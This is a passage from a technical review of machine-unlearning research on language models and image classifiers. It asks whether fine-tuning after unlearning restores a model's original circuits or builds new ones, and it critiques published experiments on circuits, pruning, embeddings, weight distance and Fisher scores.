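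In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) describe a related experiment on GPT-2-small, an early 12-layer language model. The model should complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Rebecca", and earlier research had identified the attention heads that do this. Chhabra and colleagues corrupted this ability by fine-tuning the model on sentences with the wrong final name, then fine-tuned it on correct ones. They report that it recovered its original mechanisms after very few epochs.

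That is an encouraging precedent for reversal, but the corruption was unusually easy to locate. It mostly weakened or altered existing heads instead of adding new ones to suppress the answer. The task also requires the model to copy a name from the prompt, so there is no stored fact to lose. Chhabra and colleagues used cross-model patching to copy attention patterns from a model fine-tuned only on correct sentences into the original GPT-2-small. This improved the original heads' performance, which supports their view that ordinary fine-tuning strengthens existing mechanisms. Relearning could work the same way if fine-tuning can still strengthen those mechanisms after unlearning.

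## Tests for a new circuit

Activation patching can show that an activation carries an answer, but not how the model computed it. To claim that relearning built a new circuit, one has to identify the parts of the model that now produce the answer.

A *circuit* is the set of components and connections that a behaviour depends on. The components may be attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer), MLP neurons or directions in activation space. A relearned model has a new circuit for some facts if it no longer needs the components that the original model needed for them and needs others instead. If it still needs the old components but also needs new ones, it has an extended circuit, which fits the mixture explanation better.

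### Finding the components

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* gives a good example of how to find a circuit. The task was to keep track of objects in seven boxes. A prompt might put an apple in box F and a computer in box Q, then end with "Box F contains the", which Llama-7B should continue with "apple". The search worked as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record p, the probability of the correct word.
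2. Run it on a prompt with different boxes, objects and question.
3. Copy the second run's activation into the first run along a single path, for example from one head to the output, and record the new probability p′.
4. Score the path as (p′ − p) / p. A strongly negative score means that the answer depends on it.
5. Keep the heads with the most negative scores, then look for the heads that feed into them.

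This search produced 90 heads. The researchers discarded those that contributed less than 1%, which left 72. When they replaced the output of each head outside this set with its average, the model still answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as with all its heads intact. The ratio of these two accuracies, here 1.0, is the circuit's *faithfulness*.

The search covered only attention heads and treated every MLP layer as part of the circuit. That is reasonable for a task that mainly moves information within a prompt, but it would be a serious gap in a study of relearned facts, because MLPs play a large part in recalling facts. A new circuit could form entirely within them, and this search would miss it.

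### Switching components off

Faithfulness measures whether a set of components is enough to produce the behaviour. The model may still have another route to the same answer, so a test for a new circuit also has to switch off the old components and leave everything else running.

This invented example uses four-option questions, so guessing scores 25%. The old components are those the original model needs, and the added components are those a search finds only in the relearned model.

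| Model | Nothing off | Old components off | Added components off | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 27% | 89% | Needs only the old components |
| Relearned, case A | 88% | 28% | 87% | Uses the old circuit again |
| Relearned, case B | 88% | 86% | 26% | Has a new circuit |
| Relearned, case C | 88% | 29% | 31% | Needs both sets |
| Relearned, case D | 88% | 85% | 86% | Needs neither set on its own |

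In case D, one would switch off both sets together. If accuracy fell to 25%, the model would have two routes, either of which is enough. If accuracy stayed high, the search would have missed the components that matter.

Case A is less conclusive than it looks, because some of the old components probably aren't specific to the old facts. A head that reads an author's name from the question is necessary for any answer about that author, whether relearning restored the old facts or stored them somewhere new. To tell which happened, one can teach the same facts to a retrained model and find its circuit. If that model also relies on the name-reading head, the relearned model's use of the head is not evidence of reversal. The informative components are those that the original and relearned models rely on but the newly taught model doesn't.

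The same components can also perform different computations. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* checked for this by copying the outputs of selected attention heads from one prompt into another. In Llama-7B, copying certain heads' outputs from a prompt about the third box made the model name the third object in the receiving prompt, so those heads must carry the object's position in the list, not its name or the letter of its box. They carried the same kind of information in the fine-tuned models. A relearning study would need a similar check to show that shared components perform the same computation.

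### Why low overlap is weak evidence

The number of components two circuits share depends heavily on the search used to find the circuits. Path scores rank the heads but give no natural cut-off, so the researchers had to choose how many to keep. The scores also depend on the sample of prompts and on the altered versions of those prompts.

Duplicate components make the result even less stable. Suppose heads 1 and 2 do the same job and either is enough. If a search tests head 1 first, removing it changes nothing, so the search discards it and keeps head 2. A search in the opposite order keeps head 1, so the two searches return different circuits for the same model.

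Circuit size also affects measures of overlap. The researchers repeated the search in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, and found 175 heads in each. These were roughly a superset of the original 72, so the shared heads made up at most 41% of the total. But the original 72 heads alone achieved 89% of Goat-7B's accuracy and 88% of FLoat-7B's, so the low overlap doesn't show that fine-tuning built a mostly new circuit.

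A fair comparison would run the search several times on the original model, with different prompts, and measure how much the resulting circuits overlap. It would also measure how much the original model's circuit overlaps with the one found after fine-tuning that model on the relearning data. Only if the relearned model's overlap with the original were clearly below both baselines would it suggest a new circuit, and confirming that would still require switching the components off. Chance gives a lower baseline. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 72 would share about five, and even a seemingly low overlap of 20 would be far more than chance.

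### Circuits after ordinary fine-tuning

The arithmetic models improved at tracking objects, from 66% in Llama-7B to 82%, although their training data contained no such task. The old 72 heads alone reached 73% in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B, better than all of Llama-7B. So fine-tuning had both improved the old circuit and added heads to it. In Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned on conversations, the old heads reached 65% and the full model 67%.

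This makes it reasonable to start by assuming that relearning reuses old components. However, these models began with a working circuit, whereas unlearning leaves a model with a damaged or blocked one. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied a case closer to relearning.

Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer to count letters in a string, almost always the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could succeed by counting a and adding one. Fine-tuning sharply reduced its accuracy at counting a. They then searched for neurons whose removal would improve that accuracy. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and worsened performance on the new task.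 They call such a small addition on top of an intact ability a *wrapper*.

Searching for neurons whose removal helps is a kind of training, but deleting 15 neurons could hardly teach a network to count, so the old circuit must have survived. If unlearning also adds a wrapper, relearning can easily bring the behaviour back by removing the wrapper. Higher learning rates changed the models more deeply. In transformers that Jain and colleagues compiled from a hand-written program, attention moved away from the old letter only when the learning rate was high and the data offered no shortcut.

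Their experiment with children's stories most resembles unlearning. They took models that could write stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had not previously been trained on stories with twists. Before this final training, two of the fine-tuned models and the control each wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the two fine-tuned models had reached 56% and 44%, and the control 31%. After 300 steps, the two had reached 69% and 81%, and the control 44%.

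These percentages are less precise than they seem. Nearly all the published ones are multiples of a sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, and 56% versus 31% would mean nine stories versus five. The training loss is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, to a level the control never reached.

Jain and colleagues looked for wrapper neurons after the first round of fine-tuning, before they restored the ability. Examining the same neurons after relearning would help show whether relearning had removed the wrapper. If the neurons were still active even though the behaviour had returned, relearning would have taught the model to bypass them.

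A circuit search on one model before unlearning and again after relearning would settle whether relearning restores the old circuit or builds a new one. Chhabra and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on GPT-2-small, but with corrupted training data instead of unlearning.

### When the old neurons are gone

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) found that concepts returned in different neurons. They fine-tuned three small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero, and retrained the models on the labelling task.

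Pruning lowered DistilBERT's F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.937 to 0.034, and two epochs of retraining raised it to 0.915. Some of the surviving neurons had begun to respond to place names. One that had responded most strongly to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" now also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons with related meanings were primed to take over, though they caution that the relationship isn't clear.

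The speed of recovery is weak evidence that anything had survived. The retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names, and the original fine-tuning had lasted only three epochs, so relearning the task in two epochs is not obviously faster. A useful control would be to retrain a model that had never learned the task but had been pruned in the same way.

Lo and colleagues also report that the concept moved to earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. They describe these figures as percentages of each layer's surviving neurons, but the figures add up to 100% across layers, so they appear to be shares of all the responsive neurons. Pruning had removed more neurons from the last layer than from any other, leaving that layer with only 6% or 7% of all surviving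 neurons, by a rough calculation. Its 9% share of the responsive neurons therefore doesn't suggest that the concept had moved away from it.

The results for DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret. Before any pruning, its last layer held 26% of the responsive neurons according to one table and 7% according to another. Either the ranking varies greatly between training runs or the columns have the wrong labels. Pruning random neurons also lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, while pruning the supposed place-name neurons lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385, so the targeted neurons were evidently not the ones DistilGPT2 relied on most.

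Pruning meets one part of the definition of a new circuit, that the model stops using the old components, at least if their weights stay at zero during retraining, which Lo and colleagues don't specify. It is still unclear whether the other neurons have become necessary, because a neuron can respond to place names without affecting the labels. Pruning the new neurons as well and checking whether the labels fail again would test this.

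#### What pruning can tell us about unlearning

Pruning blocks the old place, while most unlearning methods leave it available. The difference affects what gradient descent can do next. Consider a neuron that adds v · ReLU(w·x) to the output for an input x. For an output error e, the gradients while the neuron is active are

gradient for v = e · (w·x)

gradient for w = e · v · x.

If pruning has set both v and w to zero, both gradients are zero and ordinary training can't restore the neuron. If unlearning has only changed v from 2.0 to 1.5, the neuron still receives a gradient, and a small update may be enough to return v to its old value.

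So pruning experiments show that a model can use other neurons when it has to, but not that it would do so when the old ones are still easy to access. They are more relevant to unlearning methods that delete weights or reset layers. The distilled students that Kodama and colleagues trained from random weights also had no old encoding to return to. For gradient ascent, a better experiment would have the model relearn the facts twice, once normally and once with the original components switched off throughout. If the facts returned just as quickly without those components, relearning would depend little on them.

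### Parts that unlearning left untouched

Recovery might also depend on parts of the model that unlearning never changed. One candidate is the *embedding matrix*, the table that gives each token its starting vector. Many unlearning methods edit only MLP layers, so the vectors for "Hogwarts" or "wand" stay unchanged. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suggest that these unedited vectors help models relearn.

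Their method, EMBER, approximates the embeddings as combinations of at most a few hundred directions, each shared by a small set of tokens. It selects the directions that belong to the unwanted concept and subtracts them from the vectors of the concept's tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this changed at most 174 tokens, or 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues added EMBER to RMU and to CRISP, a method that trains the model to suppress features typical of the concept. For relearning, they used paragraphs about the concept that didn't directly answer the test questions. The table gives average accuracy over 18 concepts for the Llama model, which originally scored 84.4%.

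| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |

Comparing the two RMU models is more useful because they started at almost the same accuracy. Editing the embeddings roughly halved the recovery, so intact embeddings evidently make relearning easier. The difference persisted across five runs with different random seeds on a subset of five concepts. Relearning brought RMU to 67.9% on average and RMU with edited embeddings to 44.8%, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 3.4 points.

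Recovery through untouched embeddings would be neither a reversal nor a new circuit at the embeddings themselves. Unlearning didn't displace them, so the reversal fraction there is undefined, and the original model already used them. But RMU does disturb the later layers, which still have to turn the embeddings into answers. Relearning could repair those layers by reversing the change, building a new circuit or both, and comparing accuracies can't distinguish these possibilities.

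EMBER's effect also has a simpler explanation. Editing the vector for "Potter" makes it harder for the model to recognise what a question is about, so the facts might remain in the MLPs but the model might be unable to retrieve them. When Suslik and colleagues asked an edited model to name the main character in Harry Potter, it requested more context.

Results for EMBER alone support this interpretation. EMBER does not change the MLPs, so whatever they had stored about the concept was still there. Yet on the five-concept subset, relearning raised accuracy only from 40.8% to 52.6%, well below the 67.9% that RMU models reached from a lower start. Resistance to relearning is therefore poor evidence that the facts are gone. Recovery may have been limited partly because, in a model like Llama with separate input and output embeddings, training updates a token's input vector only when that token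 appears in the text. A short relearning set may rarely include some of the edited tokens.

Restoring the original embeddings in the model that was relearned after both RMU and EMBER would help to separate these possibilities. If accuracy rose from 47% to about 70%, relearning would have repaired the later layers, and only the damaged embeddings would still be limiting accuracy. If it stayed near 47%, relearning would repair those layers only when the embeddings were intact during relearning.

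Freezing weights during relearning would test more directly whether the model can work around the damage. After RMU, for example, one could take two copies of the unlearned model and fine-tune only the three layers RMU updated in the first, and everything else in the second. If held-out facts returned only in the first copy, recovery would depend on repairing the damaged weights. If they returned just as quickly in the second, the rest of the model could compensate for the damage. Activations in later layers might still return to their original values in that copy, so one would have to record them too.

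## What predicts how much returns

Circuit searches are slow, so researchers have also sought simpler measurements that predict how much an unlearned model will recover. In Xu and colleagues' runs, models with a large mean PCA distance often recovered poorly. Sondej and Yang found that fine-tuning restored mainly the accuracy lost after retain loss had risen by 0.1%. Other studies compare the models' weights or vary the relearning data. A measurement can predict how much a model recovers without showing how it recovers, though some of these experiments provide evidence about both.

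### Recovery from retain data alone

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made image classifiers unlearn individual pictures instead of whole classes. In their main experiment, they made a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 forget 500 airplane pictures, a tenth of that class. They chose atypical pictures, which a network rarely recognises unless it has trained on them. A network retrained without typical pictures still recognises almost all of them, so relearning could hardly improve on its accuracy.

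Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and circuit breaking, lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to around 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised that accuracy to nearly 100%. A retrained network scored just under 50% on the same pictures and stayed there after the same fine-tuning.

This comparison rules out fresh learning from the 4,500 airplanes in the retain set as the main cause. The retrained network had already learned what it could from those airplanes, and it recognised fewer than half of the 500 forgotten ones. The unlearned network's other 50 points must depend on something that training on the forgotten pictures had left in its weights.

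All the forgotten pictures were labeled "airplane", so a network that overused that label would also have scored well. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes. Many unlearned networks again returned to nearly 100% accuracy, while the retrained network's accuracy stayed very low.

The effect was smaller on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. SCRUB had lowered accuracy only to 85.7%, and fine-tuning on retain data raised it to 93.4%. The retrained network's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.5%.

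Fine-tuning on test pictures, which the networks had never seen, restored less than fine-tuning on the retain set. New pictures should teach at least as much about airplanes in general, so the difference suggests that familiar data helps bring back the networks' old state. But CIFAR-10's test set is only about a fifth as large as its training set. If Siddiqui and colleagues used the same number of epochs for both, the networks had far fewer training steps to recover when fine-tuned on test pictures.

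### Distance and barriers between weights

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that these networks recovered because unlearning had not moved their weights far enough. They measured the *weight distance*,

‖θ_u − θ_o‖,

where θ_o and θ_u are the lists of all the weights in the original and unlearned models. Networks unlearned with SCRUB, circuit breaking or random labels had stayed close to the original, and they recovered almost completely. Networks that had moved further generally resisted better. Siddiqui and colleagues base this on a comparison of plots and don't give a correlation coefficient.

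They also tested *linear mode connectivity*. This means mixing the weights of two models,

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_o + t · θ_u,

and measuring the loss or accuracy as t goes from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the models are linearly connected. If it rises in between, a *barrier* separates them. For example, a network that computes a·b·x gives the output x both when a and b are 1 and when they are −1. Halfway between, both weights are 0 and so is the output, although the networks at either end are perfect.

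There was no barrier between the original network and the SCRUB network, but there was one between the original and the retrained network, even though those two had started from the same random weights. Unlearning methods with some resistance to relearning also produced barriers.

These findings led to three new unlearning methods:

- **Weight Distortion** adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise alone moves it by about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66 units.
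- **Weight Dist Reg** rewards distance from the original weights during training while keeping the retain loss low.
- **Connectivity-based fine-tuning** raises the loss at the midpoint between the two models, which creates a barrier, and keeps the retain loss low in the unlearned model itself.

The table compares Weight Distortion with an older method that fine-tunes on the retain set while steadily shrinking all the weights. The relearning data contained no forgotten pictures.

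| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget accuracy before and after relearning | Test accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking weights | 10 | 94.5% → 99.3% | 93.4% |
| Shrinking weights | 100 | 41.8% → 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% → 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% → 58.6% | 89.6% |

Weight Distortion worked after a single epoch, but it lowered test accuracy by about three points. The most resistant methods generally had the lowest test accuracy.

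Connectivity-based fine-tuning produced a larger barrier than the other methods but only a small weight distance. On CIFAR-10, it resisted relearning less well than the other two new methods. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that weight distance predicts resistance to relearning more reliably than the barrier does. However, connectivity-based fine-tuning resisted relearning well on CIFAR-100. Weight Dist Reg failed on the larger ResNet-34 when they reused the settings from ResNet-18.

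A simple membership inference attack did not help predict recovery. It identified the forgotten pictures with 51.6% accuracy in the SCRUB network and 52.2% in the retrained one, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. By this test, SCRUB had erased the pictures as thoroughly as retraining had.

Weight distance can't by itself make a network resistant to relearning. Reordering the SCRUB network's hidden neurons would move its weights far from the original's without changing its outputs, and it would relearn just as quickly, because training applies the same update rule to every hidden neuron. Distance probably predicts resistance because the methods that move the weights furthest also overwrite the most information. Adding noise to every weight damages the network's stored information about all the pictures, and fine-tuning on the retain set rebuilds only what can be learned from that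 set.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes this approach further by repeatedly blending the weights with random ones. After enough rounds, the network is statistically like an untrained one. This easily explains why it resists relearning, but making it useful again would amount to training it from scratch.

### Fisher scores and collapsed models

In language models, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tried to characterise unlearning by its effect on Fisher information, the measure of each weight's influence that Xu and colleagues had plotted as histograms. Let F_o and F_u be the lists of Fisher values for the original and unlearned models on the same text. Their score is

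ΔCoFi = ‖F_u − F_o‖ / ‖F_o‖ × 100%,

where CoFi stands for Concept Fisher. Unlike the histograms, the score compares the values weight by weight, so it also rises when the predictions come to depend on different weights. (Ataee and Triantafillou compute the Fisher values in log space for numerical stability.)

They compute the score on forget-set text, on related text that the model should still handle, and on general text from Wikipedia. If the effect on general text is at least about three quarters of the larger of the other two effects, they class the unlearning as globally destructive.

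They tested 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each made with a different method using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material. They fine-tuned each model on 50 forget-set documents for five epochs and measured how much its accuracy on WMDP questions rose. The score on forget-set text correlated with this rise (Spearman rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.030). The accuracies below are averages of the biology and cybersecurity results. The original model's average was 57%.

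| Method | ΔCoFi, forget text | ΔCoFi, general text | Accuracy before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.03% | 0.21% | 57% → 57% |
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.23% | 57% → 57% |
| Obliviate | 0.08% | 0.93% | 57% → 57% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 1.85% | 40% → 56% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43% | 0.50% | 26% → 56% |
| SimNPO | 6.56% | 2.20% | 39% → 56% |
| RMU | 7.05% | 0.24% | 29% → 57% |
| Direct preference optimization | 7.60% | 0.22% | 52% → 58% |
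| Gradient difference | 2.81% | 11.40% | 26% → 26% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 15.26% | 26% → 26% |
| LoKU | 14.21% | 12.20% | 23% → 25% |

The correlation is positive, so a larger change went with more recovery. This seems to contradict Siddiqui and colleagues, but the table suggests that models recovered more because they had lost more accuracy. ATU, RSV and Obliviate had not lowered accuracy, so these models had nothing to regain. The next five models all returned to between 56% and 58%, so how much they gained depended almost entirely on how much they had lost. Direct preference optimization had the smallest gain of the five because it had removed only about five points.

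The score therefore mostly indicates whether unlearning had any effect. It doesn't predict what share of the lost accuracy will return. These five models regained nearly all of it, and the rank correlation between their scores and gains is about −0.3, though five models are too few for that figure to mean much.

Even if we ignore these groups, 11 models are too few for a precise estimate of the correlation. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The models also aren't independent, since Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, SimNPO of NPO, and gradient difference of gradient ascent. All 11 started from the same model and went through the same relearning procedure with the same settings. Ataee and Triantafillou sensibly limit their claim by saying that a large score doesn't certify durable removal.

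Models unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference or LoKU appeared to resist relearning completely. But they scored only 24% to 27% on general-knowledge questions, compared with 66% for the original model and 25% for guessing. They had lost the ability to answer almost anything, so their failure to relearn hazardous biology is not evidence that unlearning had removed that material in particular. Any claim of resistance should therefore include a test of general ability.

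Collapsed models sometimes recover. Gradient ascent on another model, Zephyr-7B, again met Ataee and Triantafillou's criteria for global destruction, but relearning raised accuracy by 16.5 points. Yi-6B also recovered from 0% accuracy in some of Xu and colleagues' gradient ascent runs. Gradient difference on Zephyr-7B met the same criteria for global destruction, but relearning raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. A large change on general text is therefore a reason to doubt apparent resistance to relearning, but it doesn't predict whether a broken model will recover.

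### Sentence form in the relearning data

Recovery also depends on the relearning text, but its topic may matter less than first reported. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, found that text closer in topic to the forget set brought back more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points out that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so one epoch meant more training steps for some than for others. With equal numbers of steps, and counting each dataset's best result, most of the advantage of closer text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

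To separate the effect of topic from that of sentence form, the paper used a Llama-2-7B model that had learned TOFU's fictitious authors and then unlearned ten of them. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other contained full-name questions in the same form as the test questions, but about different authors.

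After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored none of the missing names, even though they often contained those names. The similarly worded questions restored names within a few steps of relearning. They didn't contain the names, so the model must have retrieved them from its weights.

The paper measures likeness of form as

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text).

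The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the similarly worded set and 0.23 for the set about the same authors. The sets also differed in source, since the similarly worded questions came from the retain set and the questions about the same authors came from the forget set. Siddiqui and colleagues' results suggest that retain data can be effective for reasons other than form. Questions about retained authors in a different form would help separate these effects.

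#### Aligned gradients

The paper explains the effect by comparing the datasets inside the unlearned model. The similarly worded questions produced average activations and average gradients closer in direction to those of the test questions. If g_a is the gradient of the loss on the relearning data and g_b the gradient on the test questions with their correct answers, a small training step of size η changes the loss on the test questions by about

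−η · ⟨g_a, g_b⟩.

For example, if the gradients for the relearning data and the test questions are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a step on the relearning data helps 80% as much as a step on the test questions.

Within each answer, unlearning had also suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more than the names that followed. Fine-tuning on similarly worded answers restored the phrases, and the names came back with them. When the researchers paraphrased the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, the suppression was more even. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, relearning no longer brought back any names.

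This looks like reversal, since relearning removes the suppression that unlearning placed on the stock phrases. But the relearning text contains those phrases, so the model may instead learn them from scratch and then retrieve the surviving names. The gradient comparison can't separate these cases because it compared the two datasets only within the unlearned model, not against the original. A direct test would measure whether the activations just before the name move back towards h_o. One could also compare the weight update with θ_o − θ_u, the change that would restore the original weights.

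### Closeness and the path of recovery

If an unlearned model is close to the original, relearning may need only a small change to restore the answers. But several small changes may work equally well, so relearning won't necessarily return the model to its original weights.

A simple model has two weights, and its output is w₁ + w₂. The original weights are (2, 0), so the output is 2. Unlearning changes the weights to (1, 0), which lowers the output to 1. Relearning with gradient descent increases both weights equally, because each affects the output by the same amount. It stops at (1.5, 0.5), where the output is 2 again. The reversal fraction is 0.5, and the other half of the recovery comes from the second weight, which the original model didn't use.

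Suppose unlearning had moved the model only a tenth as far, to (1.9, 0). Relearning would then move it a shorter distance, to (1.95, 0.05), but the reversal fraction would still be 0.5. In this toy model, the distance moved during unlearning predicts how much relearning has to change, but not how much of that change is a return.

Small weight changes limit how far the relearned model can be from the original. If unlearning moves the weights by 1 unit and relearning by 1 more, the two models are at most 2 units apart. This limit favours reuse of existing components over a wholly rebuilt computation. But it is weak evidence against a small new circuit, because unlearning can greatly alter the answers with only a slight change to the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance from the original network to the unlearned one. Measuring the distance from the original to the relearned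 network as well would show whether the weights had moved back.

In an extreme case, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026, *Source-Free Class Relearning*) fine-tuned only the final layer of image classifiers that had unlearned a class, without using any pictures. They fed this layer random vectors in place of its usual input activations. They kept the layer's own labels for the vectors it classified with high confidence, and gave the forgotten class's label to those it classified with the lowest confidence. Training the layer on these labeled vectors restored recognition of real pictures from that class in several unlearned networks.

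Dehghani and colleagues avoided real pictures because training on labelled examples could build a new decision region for the class even if little of the old structure had survived. They also subtracted the recovery of a matched retrained network. For some unlearning methods, recovery still exceeded this baseline, which suggests that traces of the class remained. But they froze every layer before the last, so the activations entering the final layer stayed as unlearning had left them.

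## When behaviour recovers and activations do not

In Dehghani and colleagues' experiment, image classifiers recognised a forgotten class again although the activations entering their final layer could not have changed. A *dissociation* like this, in which behaviour and activations do not recover together, does not by itself show that the model has found a new way to produce the answers. The final layer's weights for the class may simply have moved back towards their old values, which would be a reversal just after the point of measurement.

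### Four possible outcomes

If we treat each kind of recovery as all or nothing, there are four combinations. The accuracies and distances below were measured on forget-set text, before and after relearning.

| Behaviour | Activations | Example | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Return | Yi-6B after moderate gradient ascent: 9.1% → 80.0%, distance 11.5 → 1.4 | Reversal; a general repair that also restores activations the answers don't need; new training that happens to lead to the old activations |
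| Recovers | Stay displaced | Yi-6B after RMU at a high learning rate, in part: 2.3% → 45.5%, distance 40.3 → 33.4 | New circuit; the old features in a changed form; harmless displacement; drift from fine-tuning; measurement in the wrong place; content taught afresh |
| Stays lost | Return, or never moved | Small autoencoder with a fixed encoder and a suppressed output | Suppression after the measured layer; damage that the score doesn't detect |
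| Stays lost | Stay displaced | Qwen3-14B after aggressive gradient ascent: 2.3% → 4.5%, distance 77.5 → 65.2 | Erasure; collapse of the whole model; relearning that was too brief or itself harmful |

Samanta and colleagues repaired the autoencoder by restoring a single bias. Its hidden layer was intact throughout, so a model can have intact activations and still be unable to use them. Xu and colleagues' Qwen3-14B run can't be counted as erasure, because retain-set accuracy was also only 1.3% after relearning.

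Among the language-model results, RMU and PDU at the high learning rate come closest to showing recovered behaviour with displaced activations. The same pattern appeared on the retain set. After RMU, relearning raised retain-set accuracy from 5.1% to 56.8%, not far below the original 65.5%, while 73% of the distance on retain-set text remained. After PDU, accuracy rose from 4.8% to 54.9%, with 74% of the distance remaining. A short round of fine-tuning is unlikely to have built new circuits for ordinary text, so much of the displacement probably has little effect on the model's predictions, on both forget-set and retain-set text.

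Lee and colleagues come close to claiming a dissociation between behaviour and activations when they explain why their depth score is robust to relearning. They suggest that one epoch of fine-tuning restores the model's answers by realigning its output space, without changing its deeper knowledge much. They found that relearning changed the depth score about as much in unlearned models as in the retrained one, whereas ROUGE, which compares the wording of answers, rose far more in the unlearned models.

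However, each metric had its own subset of models, so the two results may come from largely different models. Because the depth score gives the most weight to the last layers, it should fall if a relearned model again predicts the facts in those layers. Establishing a dissociation would require plotting both metrics layer by layer for the same models.

### The inference to a new circuit

Written out in full, the argument from a dissociation to a new circuit is:

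1. The relearned model can again answer questions about the forgotten material.
2. Unlearning displaced the activations, and relearning left that displacement in place.
3. The original model used the displaced part of those activations to produce the answers.
4. A model that computed the answers in the original way would have the original activations.
5. The computation that now produces the answers arose during relearning.

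If all five statements are true, relearning has built a new circuit. The first is the easiest to check, by including questions to which the forgotten answer is wrong. Samanta and colleagues' absolute-value repair would fail this check because it raised the suppressed output even when the feature was absent.

### Drift from fine-tuning

Relearning can shift activations in ways unrelated to unlearning, so a distance that remains afterwards may not be left over from unlearning. Suppose again that h_o = (3, 4, 0) and h_u = (3, 0, 0), and that practice with multiple-choice questions adds 5 to the third coordinate in any model. Relearning could cancel the whole displacement and still end at (3, 4, 5), which is 5 units from h_o, while h_u was only 4 units away. Someone who looked only at the distance would conclude that the activations had not returned, although the reversal fraction is 1.

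The original model would also end at (3, 4, 5) after the same fine-tuning, so using the fine-tuned original as the reference removes the drift. This correction matters most at high learning rates, where the published examples of partial dissociation occur. Xu and colleagues measured distances only from the original model as it was before any fine-tuning.

Repeated runs also matter at these learning rates. For gradient ascent at the learning rate used in the RMU and PDU runs, the distance remaining after relearning averaged 104.6 over four seeds, with a standard deviation of 39.7. The RMU and PDU distances have no such estimate of spread.

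### Layers, tokens and directions

The activations that remain displaced may not be the ones that matter for the answers. An average over layers can obscure the fact that a few layers have returned to their original activations. If all the layers in a 32-layer model had moved equally far, a full return in six or seven of them would reduce the average distance by only about a fifth, which is roughly the reduction seen after PDU. If those were the last layers, the answers would come back while most of the network still looked displaced.

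If the later layers' activations returned to their original values while the middle layers' stayed displaced, that would not settle whether the model had a new circuit. A new component between them might be turning the changed activations back into the old ones. Or the displacement might never have affected the answers, in which case nothing had to correct it. Patching the unlearned model's middle-layer activations into the original model would distinguish these cases. If the original model still answers correctly, the displacement is harmless to the old computation. Patching them into the relearned model would not help, because it should answer correctly in both cases.

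A score for a single layer can be similarly misleading when only some directions return. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the answers came back but the minor components stayed largely displaced.

Depending on the token measured, activations can seem not to recover when unlearning had hardly changed them in the first place. The models that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" had depth scores of only 0.039 to 0.253. If relearning only removed the refusal at the start of the reply, the activations just before each fact would show almost no return, because unlearning had barely moved them. Behaviour has recovered without the activations only if unlearning clearly moved the activations and relearning did not move them back.

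### The same function with different activations

The assumption that the same computation must produce the same activations is the weakest step in the argument. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, examined it in networks simple enough to solve exactly. Their main example has two layers and no nonlinearity:

h = W₁x, and output = W₂h.

If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the hidden activations change from h to Qh, but the output stays the same because Q⁻¹ cancels Q.

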